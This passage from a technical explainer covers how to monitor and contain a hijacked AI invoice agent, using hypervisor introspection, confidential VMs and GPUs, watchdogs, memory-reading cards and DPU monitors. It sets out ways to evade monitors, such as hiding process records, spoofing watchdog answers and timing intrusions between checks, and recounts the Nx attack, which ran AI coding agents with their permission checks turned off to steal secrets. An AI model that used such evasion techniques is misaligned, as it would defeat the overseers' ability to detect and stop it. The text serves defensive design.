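- Inspection: the hypervisor can read all of the guest's memory and registers.
- Interposition: the hypervisor can take control when the guest attempts certain operations, such as writing to a protected page.

One Livewire module, the lie detector, gets a list of running programs from the guest and compares it with the programs it finds in the guest's memory. If an attacker has altered the guest to hide a program, the two lists differ. Another module hashes the code of running programs. A third uses the hypervisor to write-protect the kernel's code and system call table, and halts the guest if anything tries to change them.

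Garfinkel and Rosenblum tested Livewire with publicly available rootkits, back doors and a worm. The write protection stopped every kernel back door they tried, and had no measurable effect on speed when nothing triggered it. The lie detector worked well against rootkits because every rootkit in the test could hide programs. However, the researchers had changed the attacks only enough to make them run, so none was designed to evade Livewire.

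Livewire can also keep the guest stopped if the observer crashes. On an ordinary machine, the agent usually carries on without its observer.

The arrangement protects the observer even from an attacker who controls the guest's kernel, as long as the hypervisor is sound. Garfinkel and Rosenblum considered that a reasonable assumption because some research hypervisors had only about 30,000 lines of code. By 2014, according to Jain and colleagues, the widely used Xen hypervisor had about 500,000 lines and 24 reported vulnerabilities. Linux had far more, but Wang and Jiang, in *HyperSafe*, doubt that common hypervisors are trustworthy because of their size and the successful attacks on them. They propose applying CFI to the hypervisor.

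### Rebuilding meaning from raw memory

From below, an observer sees only bytes and registers. To find out which programs are running, it has to reconstruct the kernel's own records from those bytes, a difficulty known as the semantic gap. Jain and colleagues describe how an observer might do this on Linux:

1. It learns from the kernel's source code how the kernel lays out the record for each program.
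2. It finds the first record at a known address.
3. It follows the pointer in each record to the next, and reads off details such as the program's name and owner.

An attacker who controls the kernel can change those records. Suppose the attacker starts a second program in the invoice agent's virtual machine to send its own payment requests. If the attacker keeps the program's record off the list while the kernel still runs the program, the observer will report only the usual programs. Livewire's lie detector could miss the program too, because both of its lists would leave it out.

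Garfinkel and Rosenblum describe a similar way to evade checks on the system-call table. The attacker makes the kernel use a different table and leaves the original unchanged, so the observer keeps checking a table the kernel no longer uses. Livewire tries to prevent this by write-protecting the structures that tell the kernel where the table is. Its designers admit that many other sensitive structures have to stay writable.

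Jain and colleagues found that existing solutions to the semantic gap all assumed the guest operating system could be trusted, even though designers often moved the observer outside that system because they distrusted it. In their view, researchers had solved the engineering problem of reading the system's data structures but not the security problem of doing so when an attacker may have altered them.

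The observer can depend less on the guest by searching all of memory for anything that looks like a program record, whether or not it is on the list. An attacker can try to disguise a record by changing some of its fields, so researchers altered the fields in a test system and noted which changes crashed the kernel. The observer can then search for features that an attacker can't change without causing a crash.

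Such searches took between tens of milliseconds and several minutes, so most systems ran them only periodically. Between two searches, an attacker could hijack the invoice agent, send a payment and remove all traces.

An observer monitoring an AI agent has more layers to reconstruct. The agent's plan is an object inside the Python interpreter, so the observer would have to use the kernel's records to find the interpreter's memory, then use the interpreter's records to find the plan. The weights are easier to check because they should stay the same between requests, so the observer can hash them. But it still has to know where they are, and an attacker might leave a clean copy there while the model uses a different one.

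### When the attack arrives as input

Isolation stops an attacker from writing to the observer's memory directly, but the observer must still read data that the attacker controls. Garfinkel and Rosenblum therefore treat everything from the guest as "tainted". For example, an attacker could connect the last record in a list back to the first, so that an observer following the pointers never finishes. An attacker could also use malformed data to overflow a buffer in the observer and take control of it. Their system, Livewire, was exposed to this because it interpreted the guest's memory with a modified analysis tool written in C, a language that doesn't prevent such overflows.

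To limit the damage, the researchers ran that tool in a separate process that could only inspect the guest. The part that decided whether to raise an alarm was written in Python, which largely prevents memory errors of this kind. It could also stop and restart the tool if the tool hung. The researchers also recommend keeping the observer separate from the hypervisor, so that an attacker who takes over the observer doesn't gain control of every virtual machine.

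The agent has the same problem. If its software has the overflow described earlier, an overlong invoice can hijack the agent no matter how well the virtual machine is isolated, because the invoice arrives through the connection the agent is supposed to use.

### Trusted execution environments

A hypervisor can't protect an observer from whoever controls it, which on a rented machine is the cloud provider. A trusted execution environment is meant to remove the need to trust them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes Intel's version, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which protects a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never have. The hardware also detects if someone corrupts the memory, moves its contents or puts back an old copy. AMD's equivalent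 is SEV-SNP. A virtual machine protected in this way is called a confidential virtual machine.

A confidential virtual machine protects an observer inside it from the platform's administrators and from an attacker who controls the platform's software, including the hypervisor. This protection depends on trusting the processor, its maker's firmware and any software with kernel privileges inside the virtual machine. The host can still shut the observer down at any time.

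This protection conflicts with Livewire's method, because an observer that relies on the hypervisor can't read the agent's memory if the hypervisor can't. The same encryption also protects an attacker who hijacks the agent through an invoice, since nobody outside can look for the injected code. The machine's signed report still describes the software it loaded at the start.

One way to protect a monitor is to run it inside the agent's confidential virtual machine, at a higher privilege level than the agent's kernel. AMD's SEV-SNP supports four such levels, and Intel has a comparable feature. The monitor can then read the agent's memory, but the agent's kernel can't write to the monitor's. The monitor still has to work out what the data it reads represents.

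### What a confidential GPU protects

The GPU that runs the model needs its own protection. Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends a confidential virtual machine to the GPU. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, the combination protects the model's weights, prompts, activations, cache and output throughout inference. The protection covers the main processor, the GPU's memory, the connection between the two, and the NVLink connections between GPUs.

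*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Nvidia's H100 GPU encrypts traffic to and from the main processor but not its own memory or its NVLink connections. Instead of encrypting its memory, the H100 blocks the host from reading a protected region of it. The later B100 generation added encryption for both memory and NVLink.

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Gu, Valdez and colleagues examined how well this works on an H100. They read every address in the 16-megabyte area through which the host normally controls the GPU. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a nonzero value, compared with only 0.02% (1,042 addresses) in confidential mode. Nvidia hasn't published what those addresses do, so outsiders can't tell whether they matter.

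Gu and colleagues also found gaps in the protection of traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU. Nvidia encrypts the contents of the commands that manage the GPU but leaves most of the accompanying information readable, including the markers that show which command comes next. A hostile host could use this information to follow the commands, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them. That would affect the GPU's control flow without changing any code or encrypted content. The duration of large transfers can also reveal their size. The researchers couldn't assess the path used by CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its GPUs, because important parts of it are closed. They reported their findings to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the accompanying information as well.

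Nvidia assumes that an attacker may control the host's operating system, hypervisor and firmware, and may intercept traffic to the GPU. Its design doesn't guarantee that the GPU will stay available or withstand sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside. Gu and colleagues note that an attacker who compromises the confidential virtual machine controlling the GPU effectively undermines the GPU's protection too. A hijacked invoice agent could therefore send altered weights to the GPU over a correctly encrypted connection.

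Tampering with a model's weights in GPU memory can change its behaviour. *GPUHammer* (2025) reduced models' accuracy by up to 80% this way.

In 2025, researchers also reported physical attacks, including *TEE.fail*, that broke some trusted execution environments. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that TEE.fail requires both physical access to the computer and control of its operating system kernel. SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD published advisories, but SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue mitigations. Both treat such physical attacks as outside the scope of their products. A company that rents its machines must therefore still trust the provider's staff and building security, even if the provider's software can't read the company's data.

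### Where to put the invoice agent and its observer

The company could put the agent and its observer in one confidential virtual machine. That would protect both from the cloud provider's software, but an attacker who hijacked the agent and then gained control of the virtual machine's kernel could rewrite the observer. Putting the agent and observer in separate confidential virtual machines avoids this.

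The first contains the agent's framework, the inference software and the connection to a confidential GPU that holds the weights. A small guard runs at a higher privilege level than the agent's kernel and lets only approved kernel code run, as SecVisor does.

The second contains the observer, its model of normal runs, the supplier list and a gateway for all the agent's tools. Only the gateway has the credentials for the bank and the order database, so the agent can't look up an order or schedule a payment without going through it. The gateway writes the trace itself, so a hijacked framework can't leave out tool calls. The gateway also holds each payment until the observer has checked it.

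With this arrangement, the observer could detect some takeovers but not others:

| Takeover | What the observer can see |
|---|---|
| Injected code in the framework requests a payment to a new account | The account isn't on the supplier list |
| Injected code pays without looking up the order | The trace has no lookup before the payment |
| An attacker tries to run unapproved code in the agent's kernel | The guard stops the kernel, and the agent's requests cease |
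| Hijacked inference software copies the normal steps but inflates an amount | The amount differs from the order |
| Text in an invoice makes the model request a payment to the wrong supplier on file | The supplier differs from the one on the order |
| Overwritten weights make the model approve a false invoice that matches a real order | Nothing unusual |

In the first two cases, the attacker has to use the gateway to move money, so the observer can detect the wrong payment without reading the agent's memory or finding the injected code. It doesn't learn how the attacker took over. The observer can recognize the inflated amount and the wrong supplier only because it can check the order database independently. If the attacker can also create false orders, the payments will match them.

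Some attacks will never reach the gateway. For example, a hijacked agent could copy confidential invoices to an outside server if its virtual machine has an open network connection. The company can reduce this risk by routing all of the agent's network traffic through the second machine, but the observer then has more traffic to check.

The gateway is now the attacker's most direct route to the observer, so it should accept only short messages in a fixed format, such as an order number, a supplier number and an amount. The observer would then never receive the text of an invoice, so a detector that looks for injected instructions would have to run somewhere else, without access to the bank credentials or the observer's memory.

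## What can an external watchdog detect and do?

A watchdog is a separate device or process that checks a system from outside and can stop or reset it. An attacker who hijacks the system doesn't automatically gain access to the watchdog, but the watchdog usually monitors only part of what the system does.

### Timers that expect a signal

The simplest watchdog is a timer, often on its own chip. The system restarts the timer regularly. If a fault prevents this, the timer runs out and resets the system.

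Suppose the invoice agent's loop must restart a timer at least once a minute. The four-byte payload that Erlingsson and colleagues describe ends by jumping to itself forever, so the loop would stop restarting the timer, and the timer would trigger a reset within a minute. But an attacker with room for a few more instructions can restart the timer from the injected code, because the timer accepts the signal from any code.

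A window watchdog also triggers a reset if the signal comes too early, so it catches faulty code that is stuck sending signals continuously. But an attacker who has measured the normal timing can match it and avoid a reset.

Other watchdogs send a different number each time, called a challenge, and require the right answer. The answer can depend on every step of the agent's loop. Suppose the watchdog sends n, the agent's reading step adds 3, its planning step doubles the result, and its acting step adds 5. For n = 4, the correct answer is (4 + 3) × 2 + 5 = 19. If a fault makes the agent skip planning, the answer is 12 and the watchdog resets the agent. An attacker who has read the code can skip all three steps and still pass the check by returning 2n + 11.

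Keeping the formula secret wouldn't help much, because hijacked code can use it, just as it can use a signing key. The timed checksums used in remote attestation are a much stronger challenge.

### Signatures for blocks of code

Mahmood and McCluskey's survey, *Concurrent error detection using watchdog processors* (1988), describes a watchdog processor as a small, simple coprocessor that monitors a system's behaviour while it runs, including which path the program takes. A watchdog needs less hardware than running a second copy of the whole system and comparing the results. The survey found that monitoring control flow and memory access can detect many errors.

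In one common design, a tool divides the program into blocks of instructions that always run from start to finish. It combines the instructions in each block into a short number, the block's signature, and stores it. As the program runs, the watchdog processor recalculates the signature from the instructions the main processor fetches. A mismatch means an instruction has changed or execution has jumped into or out of the middle of a block.

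Suppose a block contains three instructions with the values 5, 9 and 6. Its signature is their exclusive-or, which has a 1 in each binary position where an odd number of the values have a 1. The signature is therefore 10. If a stray electrical pulse turns the 9 into an 8, the signature becomes 11 and the watchdog detects the error. But an attacker who changes the 9 to an 8 can also change the 6 to a 7, which brings the signature back to 10.

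With a 16-bit signature, a random change has roughly a 1 in 65,536 chance of going unnoticed, but those odds offer little protection against an attacker, who can choose the change. Real designs use better formulas than a plain exclusive-or, but many are still easy to reverse because their designers had random faults in mind. A cryptographic hash would fix this particular weakness.

An external watchdog can miss a takeover. In some designs, the program reports which block of code it has entered, and hijacked code can send the expected reports. Modern processors also fetch most instructions from caches on the same chip, where a separate watchdog can't observe them. An attack that follows only permitted paths through the program produces only the signatures the watchdog expects.

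Chevalier, Villatel and colleagues (2018) adapted the idea to detect attackers. They monitored firmware, the low-level software that starts a computer and controls its hardware. Manufacturers sign firmware so that the computer can check it at startup, but this check misses later attacks. They added instructions to the firmware that report its behaviour to an isolated coprocessor, so the coprocessor doesn't have to reconstruct that behaviour from raw memory. An attacker who has taken over can still send false reports, but if the code reports each jump's destination just before jumping, the coprocessor receives evidence of the hijack before the attacker's first instruction runs.

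### A card that reads the host's memory

*Copilot*, by Petroni, Fraser and colleagues, describes a 2004 prototype designed to find rootkits that modify the Linux kernel. The prototype is a small computer on a card that plugs into the monitored machine (the host). It reads the host's memory directly, without going through the host's processor or operating system, so it needs no reports from the host.

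The card hashes the kernel's code and any loaded modules, and compares the results with hashes taken when the kernel was presumably clean. This can't reveal code that an attacker adds to an empty part of memory. Processors of that family didn't then mark which memory was executable, so Copilot couldn't easily tell new code from harmless data. Petroni and colleagues reasoned that new code does no harm until something jumps to it, so they also checked the table of addresses that the kernel uses to handle requests from programs. Most rootkits in their sample altered this table. The prototype didn't check the kernel's many other such tables.

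Copilot detected all 12 rootkits in the test within 30 seconds of installation. It sent its reports to an administrator's laptop over a separate cable, so a compromised host couldn't block them. The laptop also polled Copilot's card regularly, because an attacker could stop the reports by switching off the host.

The card can't pause the host's processor or read its registers. It also can't stop the kernel from changing data during a read, so fast-changing data such as the list of running programs may look inconsistent even on a healthy machine. If the kernel was already compromised when Copilot recorded its hashes, Copilot will treat the compromised version as correct.

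The invoice agent would be harder to monitor this way than a kernel. Linux keeps the kernel's memory in place, but it may move parts of an ordinary program to disk, where the card wouldn't find them. The model's weights are mostly in the GPU's own memory. A hash also can't verify the agent's plan, which is supposed to change with every invoice.

### The chance of catching a short intrusion

Copilot checks memory every 30 seconds, so it can miss an attacker who makes a change and quickly reverses it. Suppose an intrusion leaves traces for d seconds and then none, and that a check takes place every T seconds. If the intrusion starts at a random moment, the wait until the next check is equally likely to be any length from 0 to T. The watchdog catches the intrusion only if that wait is shorter than d, so

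P(caught) = d / T, or 1 if d is at least T.

A watchdog that checks every 30 seconds has a 3/30, or 10%, chance of catching a 3-second intrusion. Over ten independent attempts, its chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Catching a later attempt may be too late if the first one sent a payment.

More frequent checks slow the host more because the card and the host compete for access to memory. The table combines the formula with Petroni and colleagues' measurements on a web server.

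| Time between checks | Loss of server throughput | Chance of catching a 3-second intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.84% | 10% |
| 15 seconds | 1.59% | 20% |
| 5 seconds | 3.80% | 60% |

Checking continuously reduced throughput by 13.5%.

The formula assumes that the attacker doesn't know when the next check is due. An attacker who learns a fixed schedule can start just after one check and finish before the next, which reduces the chance of detection to zero. Random intervals prevent this. If the gaps average 30 seconds and the time since the last check doesn't help predict the next, the chance of catching a 3-second intrusion is 1 − e^(−3/30), or about 9.5%, whenever the attacker starts. Randomness keeps the chance near the original 10% but doesn't improve it. Slides from the SILM Workshop (2022) describe detection with random intervals as depending greatly on luck.

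Petroni and colleagues considered 30 seconds very cautious, because attackers typically break into a machine and return days or weeks later. A rootkit that keeps removing itself is also less useful to its owner. This reasoning is reasonable for rootkits, but an attacker who wants one payment from the invoice agent doesn't need to stay.

### Monitors on data processing units

Many data-centre servers now contain a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors and memory. It can read the server's memory much as Copilot did, and can also cut the server off from the network.

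NVIDIA sells monitoring software for its own DPUs. Its *DOCA Argus Service Guide* says Argus detects threats in AI workloads by analysing selected regions of memory, and claims that it provides a "ground-truth view" of what the workloads are doing. A later NVIDIA guide lists support only for Linux-based systems and tests on only one family of hypervisors. Another NVIDIA tool, App Shield, can check the memory pages of a chosen program. NVIDIA's example checks the pages periodically and reports a pass or a fail each time, so the sampling limit applies to it too.

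*BlueGuard* (Orenbach, Ailabouni and colleagues, 2025) reports that its DPU-based monitor detected changes 4.3 times faster than earlier work, watched tens of virtual machines at once without slowing the host, and could isolate infected machines from the network. All but one of the researchers worked for NVIDIA, so the results aren't independent.

The best independent evidence comes from a related design that doesn't use a DPU. *Remote Direct Memory Introspection* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2023) used ordinary network cards to let another machine read a server's memory, and put the checking logic in a programmable network switch. One check looks up the address of a function that the kernel uses to read files and raises an alarm if it lies outside the kernel's own code. This check took 15.5 microseconds, while the slowest of the 11 checks took 150 milliseconds. Together the checks detected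 all six rootkits tested, two of which the researchers had built from published techniques.

Liu and colleagues also tested the sampling limit with a rootkit that repeatedly changed a program's privileges and changed them back. At 200 changes per second, their system caught every one. A version that ran the checks on another server caught 57%, and a conventional hypervisor-based tool caught only about 20% once the rate passed 50 per second. The switch took about 4.5 milliseconds to read every program's privileges, so an attacker would have to reverse a change within a few milliseconds to have a chance of escaping detection.

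Even a fast monitor can miss the newest version of some data, because it may exist only in the processor's cache, where the card can't read it. An attacker who controls the kernel can also change a register so that the processor uses different page tables from the ones the monitor reads, and a similar trick can redirect the card's memory requests. These limits make NVIDIA's "ground-truth" claim look too strong, unless its hardware deals with them in ways the guide doesn't explain. An outside monitor also can't read the encrypted memory of a trusted execution environment.

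### Checking when something changes

A monitor can avoid the sampling limit by reacting to changes as they happen. Vigilare, an earlier research prototype, monitored the bus, the shared connection that carries data between the processor and memory. It raised an alarm at any write to a part of the kernel that should never change. In tests, it detected every short-lived change to those parts. A monitor that read the same memory every 50 milliseconds missed some of these changes and still slowed a memory benchmark by an average of 17.5%.

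Much of a system's data changes legitimately, however. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2013), in *KI-Mon*, extended the method to such data. Their hardware filters the traffic in three stages:

1. It discards everything except writes to memory.
2. It discards writes to addresses outside a chosen list.
3. It discards writes of values that the designer has approved for that address.

Software on a separate processor examines whatever remains after filtering. If a function pointer has only one legitimate destination, any other value is enough to raise an alarm. If an entry disappears from the list of running programs, the software has to check related records to see whether the program ended or an attacker hid it. Because the filter removes most of the work, the monitoring processor did about a millionth of the work it would have done by reading memory repeatedly.

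Lee and colleagues built their prototype around a simple 50 MHz processor whose bus they could access. Today's server processors contain their own memory controllers and large caches, so a plug-in card can't monitor all of their memory traffic. The monitor also covers only the addresses on its list.

Checking the invoice agent's actions is easier than checking its memory. A gateway that holds every payment for checking examines payments made during a tenth-of-a-second hijack as closely as those made during a week-long one. The sampling limit applies again if the company reviews payments only once a day.

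### Watching behaviour from outside

Some watchdogs monitor a system's network traffic, tool calls, or use of resources such as processor time and electricity, without reading its memory. So an attacker can't deceive them with false records in memory, and they work even if the hijacked system is encrypted or badly documented.

A watchdog that monitors network traffic can see where a machine sends data, when, and how much. It should raise an alarm if an invoice agent that normally contacts a bank and a mail server uploads a gigabyte to an unknown address. The watchdog usually can't read encrypted traffic, so it may miss stolen data sent to a service the agent uses every day. Tool calls are more informative because the watchdog can read an amount or an account number, but they don't include anything injected code does without a tool.

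Resource use is the crudest of these signals. It would probably reveal code that mines cryptocurrency on the company's GPU, but not code that only changes an account number, which takes no extra computing. Processing a long invoice may take more computing than a short attack.

None of these watchdogs can distinguish a hijack from a fault by behaviour alone, and an attacker who behaves normally will go undetected. A limit on behaviour can still reduce the damage. If the gateway allows £20,000 of payments a day and the company compares its records with the bank's every five days, an undetected attacker can steal at most £100,000 before the comparison. Comparing them daily would reduce that to £20,000 without improving the watchdog.

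### The Nx attack

On 26 August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript programs. When a developer installed one, a hidden script looked for AI coding agents on the machine, including Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. It ran any it found with their permission checks turned off and told them to search for files that might contain passwords, keys or cryptocurrency wallets. The script then uploaded what it collected to a new public repository in the victim's account on GitHub, the code-sharing site.

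According to the Nx developers' timeline, a user reported the problem on the project's GitHub page about two hours after the first malicious version appeared. npm, the package registry, removed the malicious versions about two hours later. The new repositories were public and had names that began with "s1ngularity-repository", so anyone who looked could find them. They were useful evidence, but they appeared only after the data had left the machine.

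The agents didn't alert anyone. The request came through the usual command line, so it looked much like one from their owner. A watchdog on the network might have missed the theft too, since developers' machines send data to GitHub all day. A watchdog that recorded which programs start other programs would have had better evidence, because a package installer has little reason to launch an AI agent with its permission checks turned off.

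### Stopping the system and restoring it

After an alarm, the company should first cut the system's access to anything the attacker could damage or steal. For the invoice agent, that means blocking payments at the gateway, disconnecting the machine at the network switch, and revoking its passwords and keys. None of these steps should depend on the agent, because an attacker who controls its operating system can ignore a shutdown request from the watchdog.

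Cancelling keys matters because stolen copies work from anywhere. In the days after the Nx attack, attackers used stolen GitHub credentials to make victims' private repositories public, which cleaning the victims' machines couldn't have prevented.

If possible, the company should also copy the machine's memory before resetting it. Injected code may exist only there, and a reset destroys the evidence of how the attacker got in.

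A reset removes the attacker only if everything that survives it is clean. The system may reload altered program files from its disk, and an AI agent may also reload a false supplier record, an instruction the attacker saved, or changed weights. The company therefore needs trusted copies of the program files, the agent's saved data and its weights, made before the intrusion and stored where the agent can't change them. If the company keeps backups for 30 days and discovers the attack 40 days after it began, every backup may contain the attacker's changes. Petroni and colleagues thought Copilot could repair the kernel by writing clean code back into its memory, but left that for later work.

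Automatic resets let an attacker who can trigger alarms keep the system out of service. For the invoice agent, a few hours without payments is usually tolerable. A system that controls machinery may need a safe mode, such as a simpler controller that takes over while the main one restarts.

A clean copy of the agent still contains the original flaw. If an overlong invoice hijacked the agent and is still in the inbox, the restored agent will open it and can be hijacked again, so the company has to remove the invoice and correct the flaw before restoring the agent.

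It also has to correct every copy of the flaw. Nx had an automated process that inserted the titles of proposed code changes into a command, so an outsider could inject code by writing it in a title. The developers removed this process from the main branch a few days before the attack, but an old branch still contained it. The attacker submitted a change to that branch and stole the key for publishing Nx.
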